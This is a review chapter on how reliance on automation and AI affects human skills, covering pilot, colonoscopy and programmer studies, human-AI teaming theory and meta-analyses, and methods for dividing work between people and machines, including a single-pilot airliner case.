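Breaks, rotation and better incentives may keep a reviewer attentive, but a reviewer also has to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Relying on a machine can weaken that knowledge in three ways. A practised skill can fade, as when a bookkeeper who once reconciled accounts by hand can no longer do it. A trainee who has had the machine's help since the first day may never learn the skill. Or a person may still be able to carry out an action but no longer judge well when to, like a pilot who can climb away from an abandoned landing but starts three miles too late. Refresher training may restore a faded skill, but somebody who never learned it has to start from the beginning. Any test that tells people what to do and when can miss poor judgement.

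### Airline pilots

Bainbridge expected operators who only monitor to lose their manual control skills. Airline pilots seem to keep theirs better than she feared. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand. For part of the session they also had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works through the planned route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in radio-beacon navigation, but none still practised it.

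| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding a course by hand, without autopilot or flight director | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding a speed in the same way | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Holding an altitude in the same way | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Setting the final approach course when navigating by beacon | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
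| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 pilots |

The hand-flying figures come from the arrival phase. On autopilot, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes, and the difference from hand-flying was not statistically significant. They did much worse at navigation, where only one pilot made no errors. The others lost track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. They still remembered how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly.

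The researchers also made instruments fail, which exposed problems that a test of hand-flying alone would have missed. They had secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

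Casner's group tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. Navigating by beacon may simply be harder than holding a course. A 1971 experiment provides some evidence of loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

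An airline pilot who watches a computer navigate is more active than those pilots were, and following along might preserve the skill. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Inattention may have eroded their skill over the years, or it may only have caused errors that day.

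### Doctors and colonoscopy

Clinics often judge doctors who perform colonoscopies by how many of their patients are found to have an adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous, so researchers can look for a loss of skill in ordinary records. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did this for 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the equipment automatically turned the AI on for some days and off for others.

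The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

In a before-and-after comparison, however, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggests the extra workload may have lowered detection. But the new examinations partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors may not have been much busier.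 A change in the mix of patients seems a more serious possibility. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come.

Two other results make me-too explanations about lost skill harder to accept at face value.

With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they had it. If they had merely come to depend on the AI, switching it on should have restored their old rate, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The five women among the 19 doctors also account for about two-thirds of the fall in detection without the AI. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

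Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI held steady. But doctors could have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

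Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between the patients. The trial does not rule out a loss of skill, because its margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

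Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Budzyń's suggestion that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They would then be making less effort rather than lacking the skill.

### Programmers learning something new

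Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. Their 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

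The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think sorting out those errors taught people how the library worked.

How people used the AI seemed to affect their quiz scores a great deal. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers might have learned more anyway.

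The experiment covered only one library and lasted about an hour. The participants earned a flat fee for working as fast as they could, and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Larger experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had AI help for about ten minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

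It is much less clear whether such effects add up over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who practised in a style that the paper associates with AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite competitions. People who were struggling may have turned to AI more, so the records cannot show that AI held them back. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general difficulty of studying this question. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people use AI, and the usage data available on that scale do not show what people have learned.

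### Skills people can afford to lose

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But losing a skill does harm only if someone will need it again. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate by four percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers the doctors' unaided rate by six. Patients as a whole still gain if the AI is off for less than 40% of examinations.

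These numbers are invented, and studies disagree about the real gain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found that AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. But the Norwegian trial found a gain only among less experienced doctors.

It may have been safe for surgeons to give up some of their skill in open surgery. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, not a study of patients, and it leaves out those who had complications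 before the technology improved.

Being without the machine also matters more in some jobs than in others. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy when its AI is down, but a crew cannot postpone a landing for long. And people need some skills to check the machine even if it never stops working. Programmers probably don't need to remember the exact wording of commands, which they can look up, but they do need to remember how to find errors, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* similarly warns that ultrasound trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong. Researchers have no direct evidence yet, however, that sonographers are losing skills.

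### Countermeasures

Scheduled manual practice can remedy skill loss only if it exercises the skills that are fading. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study at least sometimes flew by hand to maintain their skills, while still following the flight director's steering cues. Such practice does little to maintain skill in navigating or diagnosing a faulty instrument, the tasks that need practice most. Casner and colleagues therefore recommend practising those tasks more often and sometimes flying without the flight director.

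The Polish study suggests that practice is limited as a way to preserve skill. Once the AI was available, the doctors still performed 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, far more manual practice than most employers would schedule. If the AI did lower their detection rate, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason, and more practice would probably not help.

Simulators suit skills that people rarely use. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can help pilots keep up the thinking skills needed for manual flight. But the pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the failures no better than the rest. With only 16 pilots,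 the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults, so varying the faults would be a cheap improvement.

People can also attempt a task before they see the machine's answer. This gives them practice and may keep the answer from swaying their judgement, which Endsley and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* both describe as a risk. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when the penalty for asking was smaller, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Making people wait briefly for help might therefore encourage them to try first.

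The evidence for attempting a task before seeing the AI's answer is promising but indirect. The puzzle solvers decided when to ask for help, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have relied on it more. A better test would randomly assign some trainees to attempt each task first, then compare their unaided work with other trainees' several months later. Attempting every task first would cancel much of the time saved, so an employer could ask it of trainees, who have the most to learn, and of experienced staff only on a sample of their work.

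## Treating the machine as a teammate

Some researchers want to make the machine work with people as a good colleague would, rather than rely on practice and training to change the person. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea back about 60 years to J. C. R. Licklider, who saw the computer as a future colleague. His contemporary Douglas Engelbart saw it as a tool for augmenting human intellect, and researchers are still divided between these two views.

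Human-autonomy teaming, the modern version of Licklider's idea, means designing work so that a person and a machine are interdependent members of a team. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* counts a machine as a member only if it has a distinct role, has some freedom to act on its own and shares a goal with the people. A spelling checker would not qualify, but software that flies a drone while one person navigates and another takes photographs would. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also defines a team by its interdependent work and does not require every member to be human.

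### What a team member has to do

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people need when they work together. They agree, usually without saying so, to pursue shared goals and put some of their own short-term goals aside, an agreement the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must also be able to predict each other's actions, redirect each other when conditions change, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

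Maintaining common ground takes effort even when everyone has the same information. The researchers watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether a member of his staff had noticed the event, so he called to make sure.

The Basic Compact also requires team members to warn the others before they drop out. The autopilot that masked a Boeing 747's loss of engine power over the Pacific broke this rule. Designers usually add an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but these alarms tend to sound too early and too often, or too late.

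The table applies the ten challenges to the AI agent that compares invoices with bank records and emails customers who have not paid.

| Challenge | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Tell the worker that it cannot open some of the bank records, instead of leaving them out |
| Adequate models | Recognise that she is having trouble with one customer's account |
| Predictability | Treat the same kind of late payer the same way each month |
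| Directability | Let her exclude a customer halfway through the job |
| Revealing status and intentions | Show which customers it will email next |
| Interpreting signals | Take her repeated edits to an email as a sign that the tone is wrong |
| Goal negotiation | Ask whether she would rather collect a debt quickly or keep a valued customer happy |
| Collaboration | Treat its plan as a draft that she can change during the work |
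| Attention management | Point out the one disputed invoice among 200 routine ones |
| Cost control | Collect its minor questions so that she can answer them together |

Some of these aims conflict. An agent that keeps adapting to its operator becomes harder to predict, so the operator may hesitate to adapt to it. Every signal also takes up somebody's time. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, have a shorter list, in which people should be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. A designer who cannot meet all ten challenges could sensibly start with these two, because they let the person make up for some of what the machine lacks.

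In 2004 Klein's group thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They expected future agents to be team members only in the way a young child or novice can be. AI models can now discuss goals and interpret vague requests much better than that, but they still cannot warn people about errors they have not detected.

### Two agents, one road

Human factors researchers have often studied the person and treated the machine as something the person watches and operates. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the concept of a joint cognitive system, meaning people and machines analysed as one unit that perceives, decides and acts. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2023) extends this concept to AI. It describes the person and the AI as two cognitive agents, each with its own situation awareness, connected by an interface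 through which they can share awareness, goals, trust, decisions and control. The team's performance depends on how well the two work together, so a better sensor in a car may achieve little if the driver cannot tell what its alarm means.

The 2026 review by Gao and colleagues describes the person and the machine as cognitive equals but, like Xu's earlier work, leaves final decisions to the person. Human teams can work this way too. For example, a captain makes the final decisions on a flight, even though the first officer may know as much about it.

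*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail how a person and a machine combine what they know. Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 mph in the right-hand lane of a one-way street while its driver watches the road. The car's sensors detect a motorcycle that the driver has not seen in the left blind spot. The driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars on the right and expects a child to follow, but the car's software has classified the ball as harmless.

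If the driver acts alone, he may swerve left into the motorcycle. If the car acts alone, it will keep its speed and may hit the child. Anyone who knew about both hazards would brake and stay in the lane.

In the ATSA model, the driver and the car each go through an individual cycle of taking in part of the world, updating a mental model, acting, and taking in the result. The driver's mental model includes the ball and the likely child, and the car's includes the motorcycle. The team has a similar cycle, which consists of the world, "teaming understanding" and "teaming control". Here the team's understanding would be that a child may appear from the right and the left lane is occupied, and its control would be to brake without changing lanes. Information and actions pass between the individual cycles and the team's cycle through what Gao and colleagues call the transactive part.

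The car can easily signal what it detects, such as with a light in the left mirror or resistance in the steering wheel. The driver has no equally good way to tell the car about the child. If he brakes, the car can detect that he wants to slow down but not why, and it may speed up again once he lifts his foot. He could say "child on the right", but if saying and processing the words took two seconds, the car would travel 88 feet in that time. Such an exchange works better before the situation becomes urgent, so the driver could tell the car at the start of the street that there may be children.

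In Gao and colleagues' own example, communication goes only from car to driver. The driver is watching a film when the car detects a hazard and gives a warning with lights and sounds. The driver misses the warning at first because the film occupies their eyes and ears. Driver and car have the same information about who is driving and what the task is, but the car has no information about which of the driver's senses are free. Once the driver notices the warning and takes over, the two share control for a while, because people need time to recover after a takeover. The driver then hands the task back to the car.

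The model draws on two older accounts of how teams keep track of a situation. In Endsley's account, team situation awareness means that each member knows what they need to know for their role, and shared situation awareness covers the information that several members need. In Stanton and colleagues' theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness is spread across people and equipment. Members' views of the situation must be compatible but need not be identical, and members exchange only what the others can use. On this view, the driver needs to know that the lane is occupied, but not everything the car's sensors have measured about the motorcycle.

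Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, argue that a machine cannot share situation awareness with people because it has too narrow a range of responses for complex situations, cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise, and has nothing like pain or pleasure to signal that things are going badly or well. The second reason is out of date, since AI models now routinely reason about hypothetical cases. The argument also has less force against compatible awareness than against shared awareness, because a light in the mirror can prevent the collision whether or not the car understands what a motorcycle is.

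### What the models predict

Much of this example can be explained without a theory of teams. The simpler account that drivers need to know about nearby traffic also predicts that a blind-spot light will help. ATSA is more complicated, so it should predict something the simpler account does not.

ATSA implies that the car needs a model of the driver. If two cars have the same sensors and warnings, but only one can detect that the driver is watching a film and adjust its warnings, that car should hand over control more safely. An account of the driver's awareness alone can explain why a warning failed, but it does not require the car to know anything about the driver. The two accounts differ on this point, though engineers developed driver monitoring without needing ATSA.

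Gao and colleagues also claim that interaction between members matters more to the team than what each member knows. Researchers could test part of this claim by giving driver and car the same separate information in every trial and changing only what they could communicate to each other. The simpler account predicts that drivers will benefit from learning what the car has detected. ATSA predicts a further benefit when the car can also receive what the driver has noticed. If adding communication from driver to car made no difference in situations like the one with the ball, the model would lose much of its appeal.

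Another prediction is that more awareness is not always better. The member in the subordinate role may need less information, because absorbing it takes time and attention. This contradicts the common assumption that performance rises with situation awareness, though workload researchers might predict the same.

One of the model's claims is close to circular. Gao and colleagues write that team performance will not suffer, whatever else goes wrong, as long as teaming understanding and teaming control remain intact. Without a separate way to measure these two, a researcher could explain any failure by saying one of them had broken down. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs experimental tests and a measure of the team's awareness.

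The 2026 review by Gao and colleagues cites the group's study of an in-car display as support. The display helped drivers match their trust to the risk, but the simpler account predicts that too. The review also acknowledges that the group's models do not yet explain the best way to pass control back and forth, or how to divide mental work over a long collaboration. For now, ATSA is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a theory that predicts results.

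### How mixed teams communicate

O'Neill and his colleagues reviewed 76 experimental studies of human-autonomy teams published up to 2020. Teams with a machine member tended to perform worse than all-human teams. Training the team to work together helped consistently, and good communication helped more consistently than frequent communication. More autonomous agents tended to produce better results, but agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones.

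Seventy of the studies measured performance as an outcome, but only six examined shared mental models, which are central to the theory. All the research took place in laboratories, with student teams assembled for the experiments and little at stake. Later research has not clarified the picture much. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, which covers 104 studies published from 2015 to 2025, still describes the evidence as dispersed.

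One line of experiments used a simulated reconnaissance drone to study how such teams communicate. Each team of three had to photograph a series of targets. The navigator sent the pilot information about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good enough. Researchers compared ordinary human teams, human teams with an expert in one role, and teams in which software filled one role and exchanged typed messages with the people.

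The teams with software coordinated most rigidly, and the ordinary human teams varied their coordination most. The teams with an expert performed best. They kept to a routine when it suited the situation and changed it when it didn't.

*Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that rigidity led to worse performance when a team had to overcome an unexpected barrier. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* attributes the mixed teams' lower awareness scores partly to the agent's failure to anticipate. If the link between the navigator and the photographer failed, for example, a human pilot might notice the silence and start relaying messages, whereas an agent that only answers requests would wait to be asked.

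Anticipation also saves work on an ordinary mission. If the photographer has to ask for the altitude, the exchange takes two messages instead of the one needed when the pilot sends it unprompted. With three such items for each of 20 targets, the team would need 120 messages instead of 60. This may be why the quality of communication mattered more than its frequency, since a team may ask more questions because one member is less helpful.

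The drone experiments used agents much less capable than current AI models, which can converse far more flexibly. But a fluent agent could still fail to offer information when the team needs it, so the experiments remain a good guide to what researchers should test.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

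The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They had a small advantage in creative tasks (0.19), but this could be due to chance.

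In one set of experiments, people worked with AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. They identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

A person who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI would score the average of their own accuracy and the AI's, which is 77% for the birds and 64% for the hotel reviews. People did better than that in both tasks, so they had some idea of when to trust the AI. But on the hotel reviews they did only five percentage points better, and they needed nine to match the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

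These results apply more to advice than to teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and the person decided. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone (0.22), but with so few experiments the result could easily be due to chance.

The experiments also tested AI that is now old and was mostly not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing. But the loss appears again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a meta-analysis of 420 papers on generative AI.

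| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The intervals overlap too much for the table to show that the loss has grown. The newer estimate also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so even this update lags behind the latest models.

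As AI improves, a human-AI team could fall further behind the AI working alone, even if the team improves too. Suppose a better model raises the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90% and the team's from 69% to 85%. The team now makes about half as many mistakes, but it trails the AI by five points instead of four. If the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, comparing the team with people working alone matters more than comparing it with the AI. Otherwise, the employer should ask what the person adds.

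Dividing the work between people and AI may help. In the 2026 data, human-AI combinations did better when each side handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may also have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback,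 they tended to do better (0.3), though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.

This fits the idea that teammates have to learn each other's strengths, but no study in the set experimentally compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. Many jobs provide little feedback. A doctor may wait months to find out whether the AI was right about a scan.

### Tool or teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, who argued that a design can combine high automation with high human control, objects to the word "teammate", partly because it misleads people about responsibility. Software cannot answer for its part in a mistake as a human colleague can, by losing a licence or paying compensation. If a hospital introduced a diagnostic program as a member of the team, staff might forget that the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer are still responsible for what it does.

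He also worries that designers who try to imitate a colleague will overlook better tools. Somebody who wants to brighten a photograph can drag a slider and see the result at once, which is easier than discussing the right brightness with an assistant. According to Xu and Gao, critics of the teammate metaphor prefer "super tools" and fear that people will lose control over AI by teaming with it.

Contributors to the National Academies report reply that teammates need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and often are not in human teams. They also think three decades of research on teamwork can help designers make AI more human-centred. Their claim about inequality is a good answer to the point about formal responsibility, because an organisation can call software a teammate and still name the person responsible for it.

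The reply is less convincing about how the word "teammate" affects users. In a 1996 experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues made some participants depend on a computer as a partner, and those participants thought more highly of its information and conformed to it more. Conforming would help when the computer was right but encourage automation bias when the computer was wrong. Designers can therefore borrow from research on teams without telling users that the software is their teammate.

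The two sides differ less in their designs than in their slogans. A good tool, like a good teammate, lets people see what it is doing and redirect it. They disagree most about whether the machine should question its instructions. If a programmer tells a coding agent to delete a test that keeps failing, an agent designed as a tool would delete it, while a teammate in Klein's sense would first ask whether the programmer wanted working software or only a clean test report. Asking takes a few seconds and could prevent a serious fault, but an agent that questioned every deletion would soon be a nuisance. Negotiating over goals is most useful when the machine has information the person lacks and a mistake would be hard to undo.

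## Analysing and dividing the work between people and machines

Designers have to decide which parts of the work a machine will do, whether they call it a tool or a teammate. The traditional method is function allocation, in which the designer lists the tasks and assigns each to a person or a machine. In 1951 Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the best-known guide to this choice, in a report on air traffic control. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly with smooth and precise force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

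Designers who use the list this way assume that they can name the tasks in advance, that either the person or the machine does each task better, and that the division can stay fixed. These assumptions hold well enough for cabin pressure on an airliner. An automatic controller adjusts a valve throughout the flight, does it better than a busy pilot would, and will do it the same way next year.

Machines that learn undermine these assumptions. A company can specify what an AI agent should deliver, but the agent chooses its own steps, and people end up with tasks that nobody listed, such as finding out why it sent a reminder to a customer who had paid. The comparison of abilities also goes out of date. Machines now recognise many patterns better than people do, and a revised list might be accurate only until the next release. Even an accurate comparison can be too coarse. A coding assistant may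 be reliable on routine edits but not on those involving time zones, so code editing doesn't fit neatly into either the human or the machine column.

A fixed division also fails when the best division changes during the work. A robotaxi may need help at one junction and not at the next. Gao and colleagues criticise traditional human factors for allocating functions statically and for treating interaction with a machine as a one-way exchange of stimulus and response. This criticism is fair for Fitts's list but less fair for later research. By 1992 Parasuraman's group was studying adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine during the work. But the researchers in those experiments set the machine's reliability themselves, whereas perhaps nobody knows exactly how well a learning machine will do a task next month.

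Function allocation is still in use. SafeTeam is a European aviation project whose digital assistants include one for planning airspace and one that adds a layer of safety to landings, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Its *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) is a guide for people with no expertise in human factors. Users first break the existing work down into tasks and subtasks, then allocate the functions, and finally assess the risks of the proposed design. A beginner could follow this procedure, but because it starts from the existing work, it relies on the risk assessment to find tasks that the new machine will create.

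### Three alternatives

Cognitive work analysis starts from the limits that any workable action must stay within. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed its main ideas, and Kim Vicente set out the full method in a 1999 book. The analyst collects manuals, engineering documents and incident reports, interviews people and watches them work. The first step is to describe the system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, which Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. For an airliner, the top level is its purpose, to deliver people safely. The second is the quantities the crew must keep in balance, such as fuel and the energy stored in height and speed. The third is general functions such as thrust, the fourth is what each piece of equipment does, and the fifth is where the equipment is and what it looks like.

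The analyst then describes the decisions people have to make, the strategies they could use, who could do each part, and the skills they would need. The resulting models show what information people need, including in situations that no procedure covers. For Asiana flight 214, such an analysis might have led to a display showing that the plane was losing energy too fast, which the pilots could have acted on without understanding the autothrottle's modes. The description of the aircraft also stays valid when its software changes, because an update does not alter the physics of flight.

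Xu (2022), in *User Centered Design (VII)*, describes his earlier use of the abstraction hierarchy to study cockpit automation. He combined a survey of more than 5,000 pilots, 105 incident reports, simulator experiments that tracked pilots' eyes, and interviews about how pilots thought the automation worked. The analysis helped to show that the pilots had the basic skills but made mistakes mainly when they had to choose a procedure or reason from what they knew. The displays did not effectively present information about the goals of automated flight. Xu nonetheless recommended improving training, manuals and procedures first, because redesigning displays takes a long time and would not help aircraft already in service. The method takes a lot of expert time and has no fixed rule for turning its models into a display design.

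Interdependence analysis comes from coactive design, an approach to designing robots that Matthew Johnson and colleagues, including Jeffrey Bradshaw, published in 2014. The designer first lists the tasks and the people and machines available. For each task, the designer rates whether each person or machine could do it reliably alone, do it alone but unreliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The designer then rates whether help from each of the others would be essential, make the work more reliable, make it more efficient, or be impossible.

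These ratings show several ways of doing each task, and the designer can support more than one to provide a fallback. The designer also works out what the person and machine must be able to observe and predict about each other, and how each can direct the other. Interdependence analysis still depends on a list of tasks, and an update may make the ratings wrong. But the analysis does not assume that each task must belong to either the person or the machine.

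Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as flying too slowly near the ground. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they consider whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons why each dangerous case might happen, including that a person misunderstands the situation or a computer represents it incorrectly.

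STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions, the scenarios that could cause them, and the constraints a safe design must meet. It suits accidents like flight 214, in which every component worked. It does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and analysts can miss some scenarios.

### An airliner with one pilot

In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one person would fly an airliner from take-off to landing. A more modest proposal, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), aims to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. It would keep two pilots on board but let one fly alone in cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examined single-pilot flights. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*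 (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined the cruise proposal.

Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. Applying the same rules to airliners would therefore not keep them as safe as they are now.

The table applies interdependence analysis to four parts of the pilot's job, assuming an advanced flight deck and a ground operator who supports several flights. The ratings are illustrative but draw on the two reports.

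| Task | Pilot | Flight deck | Ground operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the pilot is unfit | Sometimes, if the problem develops slowly | Unreliably, especially if the pilot is awake but confused | Possibly, by talking to the pilot |
| Check the choice of airport | Yes, but may repeat the original mistake | Reliably for runway length and fuel, less so for the reasoning | Yes, after catching up with the situation |
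| Decide whether to divert for a sick passenger | Yes | Can list the options | Can advise |
| Land if the pilot is unconscious | No | Yes, if designers can make it reliable enough | Perhaps, if the data link works |

None of the three can reliably notice that the pilot is unfit. Today a co-pilot does this, though often nobody has listed it as a task. A co-pilot may see that a colleague is sweating, has changed colour or is making illogical inputs, and can ask a question. A list of functions might also omit going to the toilet. Healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between visits, but in the cruise study one pilot flew alone for up to two and a half hours and could not leave the seat.

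Complete incapacitation is very rare, but partial incapacitation seems much more common. European pilots in one survey reported noticing a subtle problem in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, or on one ten-hour flight in 50. The survey did not define "subtle", and Rutten and colleagues assume the answers include severe fatigue. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of medical problems, but a system that detected only unconscious pilots would miss most of what co-pilots now notice.

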